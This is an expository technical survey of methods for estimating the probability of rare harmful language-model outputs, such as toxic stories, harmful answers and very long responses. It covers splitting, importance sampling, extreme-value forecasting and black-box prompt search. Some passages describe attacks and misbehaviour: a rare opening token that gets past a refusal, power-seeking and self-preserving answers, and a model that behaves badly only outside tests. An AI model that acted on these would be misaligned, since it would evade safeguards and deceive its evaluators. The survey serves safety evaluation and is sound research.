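$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)=\sum_{\text{stretches}}E\Big[\sum_i w_i^2\,U_i\Big]+\sum_{\text{resamplings}}E\Big[\sum_b\frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b\Big].$$

$U_i$ is the variance of walker $i$'s continuation probability over the next stretch of text, so the first term measures the randomness added by sampling that text from the model. $V_b$ is the weighted variance of the continuation probabilities within bin $b$, so the second term measures the variance added by keeping some members of a bin and dropping others. It is zero if all members of the bin have the same continuation probability.

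If we never resample, all weights stay at $1/N$ and the second term disappears. The first term then adds up to $p(1-p)/N$, the variance of direct sampling. Resampling helps if it gives small weights to the walkers whose futures are most uncertain, as it did with "Sure, first". It hurts if it makes the weights unequal without separating promising prefixes from the rest.

For large $N$, the variance is about $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ depends on the bins and on how the places are divided among them. The method then needs fewer samples than direct sampling exactly when $\sigma^2<p(1-p)$, by a factor of $p(1-p)/\sigma^2$. For fixed bins, the best number of places for a bin is proportional to its total weight times $\sqrt{U_b+V_b}$, where $U_b$ is the average of $U_i$ in the bin. Equal shares are a simple substitute. The large-$N$ formula also assumes that the bins are fixed in advance, but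 in practice the walkers partly determine them, so Liu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

The bins can steer a run away from part of the event. In the earlier database example, overwriting has probability 9 × 10^-6 and the delete command 10^-6. Suppose the bins recognise only the approach of a delete command, and half of 1,000 walkers stay in the ordinary bin. The chance that one of those 500 overwrites the database is 0.0045, so more than 99% of runs miss this route and give an estimate of around 10^-6, a tenth of the true value. Importance sampling did worse, finding this route in only one run in a million.

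Walkers in the same run often share ancestors, so we can't calculate a confidence interval by treating them as independent samples. We have to repeat the whole run instead.

### Tests on toxic stories and harmful requests

A short prefix often contains no sign of what will follow, so applying the judge's score to the unfinished text may not be a useful way to form bins early on. Liu and colleagues therefore start by using a standard clustering method to group prefixes with similar internal model activations, then switch to the judge's score at a fixed later checkpoint. Unlike binning by score alone, this hybrid needs access to the model's internals.

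They first tested it on TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The event was a classifier rating the story as highly toxic. For one prompt, about a girl and an old cabinet, a reference sample of 1,048,576 ordinary outputs gave a probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. Each run of each method was limited to 14,336 samples.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with estimate zero | Gain over direct sampling |
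|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, layer 4, all tokens | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.00 × 10^-5 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hybrid, layer 3, last token | 1.19 × 10^-5 | 2.93 × 10^-5 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Judge's score only | 1.86 × 10^-5 | 4.79 × 10^-5 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 × 10^-5 | 7.00 × 10^-5 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 3.72 × 10^-5 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10^-5 | 4.31 × 10^-5 | 12.5% | 0.47 |

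The gain is the variance of direct sampling with the same budget divided by the method's variance between runs. Liu and colleagues don't give a gain for the last two methods, so the values shown are calculated with the same formula. With a gain of 2.16, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 3.7 million samples instead of 8.1 million. This saving is small compared with the six-stage example, and it is the best result among several choices of layer. The hybrid's clearest advantage is that it nearly always finds at least one output with the property, whereas direct sampling with 14,336 outputs would give an estimate of zero 84% of the time.

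The data can't support the paper's fine distinctions between methods. The paper ranks them mainly by how close their mean estimates come to the reference, with the best hybrid off by 1.0% and twisted sequential Monte Carlo by 10.5%. But the reference rests on about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%, and the mean of the best hybrid's runs is also uncertain by about a quarter. The number of runs is unclear too, because the paper gives it as 40 but the shares of zero estimates for Weighted Ensemble fit 34.

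The second test used Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests and the StrongREJECT judge, with 1,024 samples per run, five runs, and references from 10,000 ordinary outputs.

| Type of request | Reference | Hybrid | Activation steering | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 | 0.0179 | 0.0118 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | 0.0213 | 0.0079 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0057 | 0 |

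The hybrid comes closest each time, but these events are common enough to estimate by direct sampling. With 1,024 ordinary outputs, direct sampling has a standard deviation of 0.0050 for the first request and 0.0060 for the second. The hybrid's spread between runs was no better, at 0.0052 and 0.0076. For illegal goods, the hybrid's spread was less than half that of direct sampling, though five runs are too few to measure a spread well.

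The two rival methods also seem to have been poorly tuned. They are supposed to make harmful answers more common, but for the first two requests they produced harmful answers less often than the original model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how Weighted Ensemble compares with a well-built proposal.

### Reusing samples for a new event

When the definition of harm changes, a finished run can be reused. Liu and colleagues show that its weighted outputs give an unbiased estimate of the probability of any new event, and the proof above doesn't depend on what the bins were designed to find. Reusing the run only requires keeping all the finished outputs, including the harmless ones, and applying the new judge to them.

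Importance sampling can fail here because a proposal built for the old event may almost never produce the outputs that a wider definition adds. Nearly every run then misses those outputs, as happened with the neglected route in the database example.

In the experiment, another story prompt had a probability of 4.39 × 10^-5 of leading to a toxicity score of at least 5. Lowering the threshold to 3 raised the reference probability to 2.89 × 10^-4. The estimates for the new threshold reused the samples drawn for the old one. The hybrid versions of Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 2.85 × 10^-4 and 2.95 × 10^-4, and the version that used the score alone gave 3.30 × 10^-4. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering gave 1.13 × 10^-4 and 1.21 × 10^-4, about 60% below the reference.

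This change of definition was easy because the new event consists of milder cases of the old one and the bins already sorted stories by toxicity. If a new definition covered a kind of harm that the bins had ignored, most of the outputs with that harm would be among a few heavy walkers. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be noisier than one from direct sampling.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

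In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function $\psi(s)$, called a twist, to approximate the continuation probability up to a constant factor. They use the twist to choose which prefixes to copy, and can also use it to change how they draw the next token.

Suppose a method draws token $u$ after prefix $s$ with probability $q(u\mid s)$. The prefix then gets the weight

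$$\frac{p(u\mid s)\,\psi(su)}{q(u\mid s)\,\psi(s)}.$$

The method copies prefixes in proportion to these weights, gives the copies equal weight, and goes on to the next token. We set $\psi$ to 1 for the empty prefix, 1 for finished outputs that have the property, and 0 for finished outputs that don't. The intermediate values of $\psi$ then cancel when we multiply the weights along an output, and the product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. As with other proposals, the estimate is unbiased only if the method can reach every output in the event.

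If $\psi$ were exactly $g$ and $q$ were the ideal proposal of the previous section, the first weight would equal the answer and all later weights would be 1. If $q$ is instead the original model, every token comes from $p$ and the twist only guides the copying, as the bins do in Weighted Ensemble. An inaccurate twist increases the variance but doesn't bias the result.

The hard part is training the twist. Yang and colleagues explain that when the target is only whether an output has the property, training contrasts outputs that have it with other outputs, so it needs examples that have the property. If the property has probability $10^{-7}$, finding one example takes about ten million ordinary outputs. They left the method out of their main comparison for this reason. In the test on Llama-3.1-8B, the method found no harmful answer to the request about illegal goods in any of the five runs,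 even though the probability of such an answer was about 1 in 400.

### Editing whole outputs

Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry, to change a complete output repeatedly. Each step cuts the current output at a random position, has the model write a new ending, and then keeps either the new version or the old one. The sequence of versions is a Markov chain.

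A number $\phi(x)$, such as a toxicity score, guides the choice. The chain is meant to produce outputs from a tilted distribution,

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where a negative $\lambda$ favours high scores and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For outputs of fixed length, the rule is to accept the new version $y$ with probability

$$\min\big(1,\;e^{-\lambda(\phi(y)-\phi(x))}\big).$$

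The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio because the model generated both endings. With $\lambda=-2$, a change that raises the score is always accepted, and one that lowers it from 3 to 2.5 is accepted with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. In this form, the method doesn't need token probabilities, only the ability to sample continuations of a given prefix.

To get back to the original distribution, Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values $\lambda_k$ and pool their outputs. If a share $\alpha_k$ of the samples comes from $\lambda_k$, each output gets the importance weight

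$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{-\lambda_k\phi(x)}/Z(\lambda_k)}.$$

The constants $Z(\lambda_k)$ are unknown, but each is an average that we can estimate from the same pooled samples. This gives as many equations as unknowns, and a standard program solves them. Neighbouring values of $\lambda$ must produce overlapping scores, because the overlap puts the chains on a common scale.

They tried this on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller model, with outputs of 100 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". One score was the logarithm of the output's probability. The other was a readability index that rises with word and sentence length, so high values are unwanted in a model that writes children's stories. For each score, direct sampling and the Markov chains each used about 400 million tokens.

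The chains gave estimates for scores that none of 4.2 million ordinary outputs reached, at densities orders of magnitude lower. Their relative confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower, but the estimates there hadn't fully settled. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their whole value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude. A Markov chain's estimate, unlike Weighted Ensemble's, is correct only in the limit of a long run, so the lower bound from Markov's inequality doesn't apply to it.

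Many of the outputs with the highest readability index repeated one syllable over and over, as in a character called "Trurururu", and the index counted the result as very long words. The model gave some of these texts a high probability although nothing like them was in its training data. Reading the rare outputs showed that the index measured something other than difficult writing, which the estimated probabilities alone would not have revealed.

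Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, each being the appearance of a given token in the output. The method was accurate for moderately common events but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10^-5. They attribute this to the chain's small steps, which rarely take it from one kind of output to a very different one. They also object that the original experiment's tail estimates are unverified, because they were compared only with direct sampling, which has no data in the far tail.

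The chains had 1.38 times the computing time of one 128-sample estimate with Yang and colleagues' method, including its training. Judging by the computing times in their paper, this was enough to generate roughly 100,000 ordinary outputs. That many outputs would contain, on average, one hit for an event with probability 10^-5, and usually none for rarer events. So the chains did no better than direct sampling on the rarer events. But they had far less computing time per event than the eight million outputs in the original experiment took, and the test doesn't show what a longer run would find.

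A yes-or-no property doesn't guide the chain toward outputs that have it. If $\phi$ is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, the chain accepts every change from one harmless output to another, so it reaches a harmful output only by chance. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such properties need a smoother substitute score that rises as the output gets closer to the event.

### Milestones for agents

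Evaluators of AI agents use a simpler form of splitting to estimate how often an agent completes a task it almost always fails. They divide the task into milestones, test each stage separately, and multiply the success rates:

$$P(\text{success})\approx\prod_i P(\text{milestone } i\mid \text{milestones } 1,\dots,i-1).$$

With four stages that each succeed 10% of the time, the estimate is $10^{-4}$, and a few hundred attempts per stage are enough to measure it. In a related method, an expert helps the agent by choosing among several actions the agent suggests, and the evaluators reduce the measured success rate to correct for the help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that both methods have lower variance than direct sampling but tend to underestimate the true success rate.

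The product of the stage probabilities can be too low because it counts only successes that pass through every milestone. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.001 along the planned route and 0.004 by a shortcut, the milestone estimate covers only a fifth of the total. Evaluators also usually start each stage from a prepared state, which may differ from the states the agent would reach by itself. With expert help, suppose the expert picks the best of ten actions and the evaluators multiply by 1/10 for each choice. If four of the ten actions would have led to success, the right factor is 0.4, and after five such choices the estimate is about a thousand times too low. For a dangerous task, an underestimate makes the agent look safer than it is.

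Weighted Ensemble avoids these assumptions because its walkers continue from states the agent reached, and its bins don't exclude any route. But copying an agent's prefix also requires copying the agent's environment, including files, running programs and accounts. This is possible on a virtual machine that can save and restore its state, but not on a live website.

### Events that no prefix foreshadows

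All these methods help only when some prefixes are more likely than others of the same length to lead to the property. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command with probability $10^{-8}$ at each of 1,000 steps, whatever it has written so far. The total probability is about $10^{-5}$, but until the command appears, all prefixes of the same length have the same continuation probability. Sorting them into bins doesn't help, and giving them unequal weights can only make the estimate worse than direct sampling.

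If we know which token to look for, we can simply add up its next-token probabilities along ordinary outputs, without waiting for it to appear. Yang and colleagues computed their reference values this way. A proposal, or a twist that changes the draws, can also make the token more common directly.

Splitting is harder when the decisive token is unknown. Nazeri and colleagues' tree search found an unlikely opening token after which a model answered a dangerous request that it normally refused. If such a token has a probability of one in a million, splitting needs about a million walkers before one is likely to draw it. Until one does, there is no promising prefix to copy, however good the bins are.

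## Estimating when the prompt is random too

The methods described so far estimate the probability of a property for one fixed prompt. But users send many different prompts, and a developer usually wants a probability that covers them all. If $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the next prompt is $c$, the overall probability is an average over prompts:

$$P(E)=\sum_c \pi(c)\,P(E\mid c).$$

Very different models can have the same average. Suppose a "concentrated" model fails half the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while a "uniform" model fails with probability 5 × 10^-5 on every prompt. Both have $P(E)=5\times10^{-5}$, but they behave differently in tests:

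| | Concentrated | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in 10,000 outputs, each from a new prompt | 39% | 39% |
| Chance of a failure in 10,000 outputs from one random prompt | 0.01% | 39% |
| Expected failures in 100 further outputs from a prompt that has failed once | 50 | 0.005 |
| Relative standard error with a million outputs, 100 per prompt | 100% | 14% |

If we use a new prompt for every output, the relative standard error is 14% for both models, but we can't distinguish them without rerunning the prompts that failed.

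The two models also need different remedies. With the concentrated model, a developer can search for the bad prompts, then block them or train the model to handle them. An attacker who knows a bad prompt needs only two attempts on average. The uniform model has no bad prompts to find, so searching prompts and filtering inputs are useless. Filtering outputs and cutting off unlikely tokens both help. Limiting repeated requests also works, because an attacker can only keep trying and needs 20,000 attempts on average.

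### Random prompts and a model that takes the top token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the case in which only the prompt is random. Their model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so $P(E\mid c)$ is either 0 or 1, and $P(E)$ is the share of prompts that trigger the event. The event is that a chosen target token $t$ comes next. With $z_v(c)$ for the score of token $v$ after prompt $c$, its probability is

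$$P_{c\sim\pi}\big[z_t(c)>z_v(c)\ \text{for all } v\neq t\big].$$

They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of prompt, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code. The prompts had 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently at random. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,536 model runs, too few to expect direct sampling to produce a given target token even once.

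Two of the methods search for prompts that trigger the target token. Both are forms of importance sampling, with the prompt drawn from a changed distribution instead of the output. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position separately:

$$q_i(v)\propto \pi_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the original distribution at position $i$, and $s_i(v)$ estimates how much token $v$ at that position raises the target's score on average. The estimate comes from the gradient, which linearly approximates the effect of replacing a token. With $T=1$, if one token raises the score by 2 and another has no effect, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's grows about sevenfold. The method starts with $s_i=0$ and updates it after each batch of prompts.

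ITGIS doesn't handle combinations of tokens well. If the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are equal, no single token raises the score much on average. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore uses the score of the whole prompt, with $q(c)\propto\pi(c)\,e^{z_t(c)/T}$. It can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change so that in the long run the prompts follow $q$.

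### Estimating without an example

If neither search finds a triggering prompt, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's other two methods don't need one, because they extrapolate from the numbers the network computes for ordinary prompts.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the last activation vector, from which the network computes its scores. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the vectors. Rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
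2. Find the shortest rescaled vector that makes $t$ the top token, and split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$.
3. Combine every $a$ with every $b$. The estimate is the share of these $n^2$ combinations that make $t$ the top token.

Suppose the model outputs the target token only when $a$ is unusually large and $b$ is also unusual. Among 1,000 prompts, one has the large $a$ and a different one has the unusual $b$, so no prompt triggers the token. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives a million combinations, one of which has both, so the estimate is 10^-6. This is reasonable if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but if a large $a$ rules out the unusual $b$, the true probability is zero. Rescaling makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent.

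The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It fits a normal distribution to this difference and uses the fit to estimate the probability that the target has the highest score.

Extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output even when searching for an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, which is a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives each value a probability of about 2^-256.

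The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates missed the reference values, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The last row shows the result of using the same estimate for every target token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
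| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The search methods worked better than extrapolation. MHIS did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD stopped improving with larger samples while it was still worse than the search methods, so its main problem is the assumption of independence.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation partly because developers could train the model to lower the estimate itself. This would be an alternative to searching for prompts to use as training data, which extrapolation does not produce. But such training may lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without making the event rarer.

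### From one token to a whole answer

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular next token could block it. Their event, that the target token is the model's top token, also leaves out the risk from random sampling. A model that gives the target token a probability of 5 × 10^-5 after every prompt would almost never have it as its top token, so their method would report a probability near zero for that model.

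For a model that always takes the top token, a property of the whole answer is still a yes-or-no function of the prompt, so the definition still applies. Wu and Hilton suggest, for example, defining "the output is buggy code" by whether GPT-4 labels it as buggy when asked. The methods are harder to apply. QLD works because one vector determines the next token, but a 300-token answer depends on 300 such vectors and on the judge. The gradient searches need a score that changes smoothly with the prompt, and a judge's verdict on a finished text does not. ITGIS also requires the words in a prompt to be independent, but in real prompts they are related.

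### Scoring the estimates

The errors in the table are smaller than those of the methods' raw output. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often produce. They therefore replaced each estimate $x$ by $ax^k+b$, with constants chosen to minimise the loss on the other target tokens, and made a similar adjustment for the errors shown above.

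Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment requires the true probabilities. In practice nobody has them, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so that one can score the raw estimates:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. The average over target tokens weights each one by $p^{\alpha-2}$, so the loss depends mainly on the ratio of $\hat p$ to $p$. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, it is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. With $\alpha=1.5$, the loss is about 3.0 for both errors.

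The loss still needs true probabilities, but only to grade the methods. The penalty for a zero estimate depends on $\varepsilon$, but Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that applies splitting to activation vectors instead of partial outputs. They record the last activation vectors for 65,536 random prompts and fit a probability distribution to them, using a Student t-distribution for each coordinate because it makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. Each vector's score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when the vector's score reaches zero.

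The method starts with 2,000 vectors. It sets a threshold that the best 40% reach, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, without falling below the threshold. The method repeats this with higher thresholds until the margin reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the survival rates from each round. A probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds, because $0.4^{23}$ is about 7 × 10^-10.

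They tested it on the same models, prompts and range of probabilities, from 10^-9 to 10^-5. These are the losses with $\alpha=1.5$ for three kinds of prompt on the four-layer model:

| Prompts | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |
| Capitalised Python names | 1,167 | 561 | 91 | 13 |
| Python code ending in a colon | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11 |

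The ranking of the methods is nearly the reverse of Wu and Hilton's, mainly because the search methods are now penalized for estimating zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results. On average over all eight kinds of prompt, activation splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, which penalizes overestimates less, QLD did better than activation splitting because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

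None of the methods is accurate yet. The loss would be 11 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 55, although a few very bad estimates can dominate the average. The size of the error has a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across tokens. The reference values add a little noise, because a token with probability 10^-9 appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs.

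Activation splitting also relies on assumptions. The fitted distribution treats the coordinates as independent, and a poor fit in its tails caused severe underestimates for hexadecimal strings. The random steps can also reach vectors that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore call the result diagnostic evidence and advise checking it against real inputs.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

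Jones and colleagues start from the probability of failure for each prompt, $p_i=P(E\mid c_i)$, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and forecast how high it will get among many thousands. They first convert it to a score,

$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

which rises with $p_i$ and can take any value, so an extrapolated score never corresponds to a probability above one.

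Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many independent random values. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three types as the number of values grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$ is then approximately a straight line for high scores:

$$\ln P(\psi_i>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

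They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, we set the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ and solve for $\psi$ (the paper's solution has the wrong sign in front of $b$). Converted back to a probability $Q(n)$, the result is a power law:

$$Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}},\qquad \psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad -\ln Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{-1/|a|}.$$

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 level is 10^-8 and the one-in-1,000 level is 10^-6. The negative logarithm to base 10 has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. The forecast is that it falls by a quarter again with each further factor of ten:

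| One prompt in | Failure probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-8 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10^-6 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^-4 |
| 1 million | 0.003 |

To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000 or more, mostly based on the probability of a single harmful sentence or keyword. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

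| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among $n$ prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from the extreme-value method were too low 34% of the time, and those from the normal distribution were too low 72% of the time.

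Forecasts were much closer in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 from using the highest value in the sample. They also tested whether system prompts make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, and 0.19 on the harder cases in which no prompt in the sample had made such an answer more likely than not.

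### Where the forecast fails

The forecast uses only ten data points, so it depends heavily on which prompts are sampled. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error for the highest probability from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A sample can also miss the relevant tail completely. With the concentrated model, 1,000 prompts have a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones, which fail half the time. The line then describes only the harmless prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They argue for the Gumbel type in particular by analogy with how a language model's training error falls as training grows, and they suggest testing which type fits best in each case.

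When failure probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling, sampling noise can create the appearance of a tail of prompts with high failure probabilities. Suppose that 1,000 prompts all fail with probability 0.01 and we draw 100 outputs from each. The highest observed rate will typically be 5% or 6%, and extrapolating a line through the ten highest rates would suggest even higher failure probabilities, although every prompt's true probability is 0.01. Fresh outputs from those ten prompts would reveal the error, because their average failure rate would drop to about 1%.

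The tests covered up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this.

### Models that return only text

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from prompts and responses alone. Its method, RareTrap, doesn't need the tested model's token probabilities because it constructs its own prompt distribution.

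Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model, where every token has a position. RareTrap replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a text. The text is rarely something a person would write, but its distribution is fully specified.

The search is a form of splitting that repeatedly changes the 200 numbers. In one test the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. RareTrap drew 1,000 prompts and took the 100 with the longest responses, which had at least 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to their numbers, following a rule that preserves the normal distribution, and kept a change only if the new response still had at least 878 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000 prompts, the longest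 tenth of the responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next set at least 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335=3.35\times10^{-4},$$

from 3,700 model runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 0.013. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit and the user would have received no text.

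In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs lay within the 95% confidence interval. All four probabilities were large enough for direct sampling to measure, and Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. Length and repetition also suit the method because they increase gradually, unlike a judge's yes-or-no verdict.

The estimates depend strongly on the surrogate. The table shows the probability that a response has at least 20,000 tokens when the prompts come from the tested model's own embeddings or from those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

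| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Only the right-hand column compares the models on the same prompts. Even with the same surrogate, the results depend on the formula. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the formula with one that ignores how the tokens are arranged in the embedding space, the median response of Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 to prompts from its own embeddings fell from more than 20,000 tokens to 592. They state that the probabilities are reference values for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

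### When real prompts differ from the test

All these methods measure an average, or a tail, under a prompt distribution that somebody chose. If real prompts follow a different distribution $\pi'$, the probability becomes

$$P'(E)=\sum_c\pi'(c)\,P(E\mid c).$$

The uniform model's probability of failure stays the same when the distribution of prompts changes. For the concentrated model, suppose that people share the bad prompts online until one prompt in 100 is bad. Its probability of failure rises from 5 × 10^-5 to 0.005, although the model hasn't changed and the original measurement was correct.

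If no prompt is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the test, then $P'(E)\le r\,P(E)$. We can estimate $r$ for familiar kinds of prompt, but $r is infinite if any prompt in use could never come from the test distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. They note that users may still find new applications and attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. They also propose measuring failure probabilities on live traffic and updating the forecast as the traffic changes.

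Wu and Hilton consider a harder case, a model that recognises tests and behaves badly only in real use. They suggest choosing a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This makes $r$ finite but possibly enormous. With $r=10^6$, showing that the failure rate in use is below one in 1,000 requires showing that the failure probability under the test distribution is below $10^{-9}$. That is at the edge of the range in which researchers have tested these estimators, where the estimates are often off by more than a factor of ten. The definition of failure must also be strict enough that random inputs don't trigger it by accident.

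An attacker doesn't draw prompts from a fixed distribution. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover attackers who write many requests without learning from the responses. RareTrap shows how much learning from responses can help. In the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, about a third of the last 1,000 samples, including some repeats, led to a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Drawing 3,700 prompts at random would have produced about one such response. Anyone who can send prompts and read the responses can run the same kind of search.
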